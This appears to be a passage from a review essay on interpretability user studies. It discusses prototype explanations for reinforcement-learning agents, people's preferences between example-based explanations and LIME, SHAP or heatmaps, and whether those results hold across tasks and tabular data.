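People had to choose those prototypes by hand. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) automated the choice, but the method again required classes, and many agents output continuous values, such as how hard to brake. The method therefore classifies each situation by which output is largest, ignoring its sign. A small network then learns a centre for each class, and the nearest real situation becomes the prototype. In a simulated racing car, the classes are accelerate, brake, left and right. For a humanoid robot with 17 controls, turning a joint either way falls into the same class, so a single prototype can't represent both directions.

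The agents performed about as well with the new prototypes as without any. In the car racing task, the average reward was 220.9 with them and 219.6 without. The reward fell to −10.2 when a variant learned its prototypes together with the task, using cluster and separation costs. ProtoPNet's training method, which reduces accuracy only slightly on bird images, therefore failed badly here.

Vamshi and Yang then tested whether people could predict the car's behaviour, using two groups of 25. One group saw the prototypes. The other, the black-box group, read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 situations. The car drove safely in the ten familiar situations, and the groups gave these similar ratings. It failed in the other ten, which contained new types of road and red obstacles. For these, the prototype group's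 ratings were more accurate, while the black-box group tended to overestimate safety.

This is encouraging, but Vamshi and Yang plot the ratings without significance tests. The design also can't show whether participants understood the agent or only noticed that a situation was new. Every unfamiliar situation ended in failure, so a participant could do well by rating anything unlike the prototypes as unsafe. That rule would be useful as a warning, but it would be wrong whenever the car drove safely on a new road. Including such cases would help test whether participants understood the agent. The black-box group also saw no reference pictures, so randomly chosen pictures of normal driving might have helped as much as prototypes.

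Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. The automatic prototypes matched hand-picked ones for acceleration and scored slightly lower for the other actions.

### From photographs to tables

Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a user study, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020), as evidence that people prefer examples. The study collected 4,970 choices from 455 people on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed an input and the model's prediction with two explanations, and participants picked the better one. The example-based method, ExMatchina, showed the training examples with the most similar activations. The study compared it with LIME, Anchor, two kinds of heatmap and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features. The table shows how often participants chose each method when it was offered.

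| Explanation | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ (heatmap) | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Saliency map (heatmap) | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |

Participants preferred LIME and SHAP to examples for tweets, and the study didn't measure comprehension. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore overstate its findings when they describe a consistent preference for examples, and better comprehension of them, across images, text and audio.

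People may prefer a less accurate explanation to a more accurate one. Jeyakumar and colleagues observe that a heatmap might mark the sky as the reason for the label "airplane", while people would rather see the airplane marked. If the network does rely on the sky, the heatmap that marks the sky is more informative, though less popular. Ramaswamy and colleagues included example images in their study partly because people prefer them, but participants identified the model's output no better with example images than with concepts.

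The heartbeat result also depends on who took part. Jeyakumar and colleagues doubted that the average participant could interpret the recordings, so they supplied the correct label in the attention checks. Participants could see that two curves had similar shapes but couldn't judge whether the similarity was medically relevant. A cardiologist could judge this and might choose differently.

Jeyakumar and colleagues left out tables, reasoning that tabular models are usually linear models or decision trees, which people can interpret directly. Of the four types of data they covered, text is probably the closest to a table, because people have to read both piece by piece. Words and columns also have their own meanings, which suits a method like LIME that scores them one at a time. The researchers also report that the nearest tweets sometimes seemed unrelated to the input. The same can happen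 with table rows if the distance measure is poorly chosen.

On this reasoning, the study supports feature scores more than examples for tabular data. Hase and Bansal's small experiment also found that LIME helped people predict a tabular model's output more than prototypes did. Jeyakumar and colleagues tested only whole examples, so their results provide no direct evidence about prototypical parts, which Karolczak and Stefanowski mainly advocate.

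### One protocol, several tasks

The best way to check whether a finding carries over is to run the same protocol on more than one task, as several of the user studies did.

| Study | Tasks | Did the result hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Jeyakumar and colleagues | Four types of data | People preferred examples for three, but not for tweets |
| Colin and colleagues | Three image tasks | Heatmaps helped in two, but not with foxes |
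| Geng and colleagues | Three image tasks | VisionLogic beat no explanation only for huskies and wolves |
| Hase and Bansal | Census records and film reviews | LIME's gain on records almost vanished on reviews |
| Bogani and colleagues | Emails and birds | Fixed concepts protected people from wrong labels only on emails |
| Das and colleagues | Two games | Full lists of reasons helped in Connect 4, but not in Lunar Lander |
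| Bansal and colleagues | Three text tasks | Explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy |

No explanation in these studies kept the same advantage on every task. Some of the variation may be chance, because a benefit of the same true size can be statistically significant on one task and fall just short on another. This is most likely in small studies such as Hase and Bansal's. Chance is a much less plausible reason for the drop from 89.6 to 43.7 per cent in Jeyakumar and colleagues' study, where the margins of error were below four points.

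The tasks also differ in several ways, including how familiar the material is and how often the model is wrong, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. To test the claim about tables, researchers could show the same records to one group as rows of numbers and to another as simple charts, with identical examples and feature scores. If the examples helped only the group with charts, then examples probably helped with photographs and heartbeats because people can compare pictures easily.
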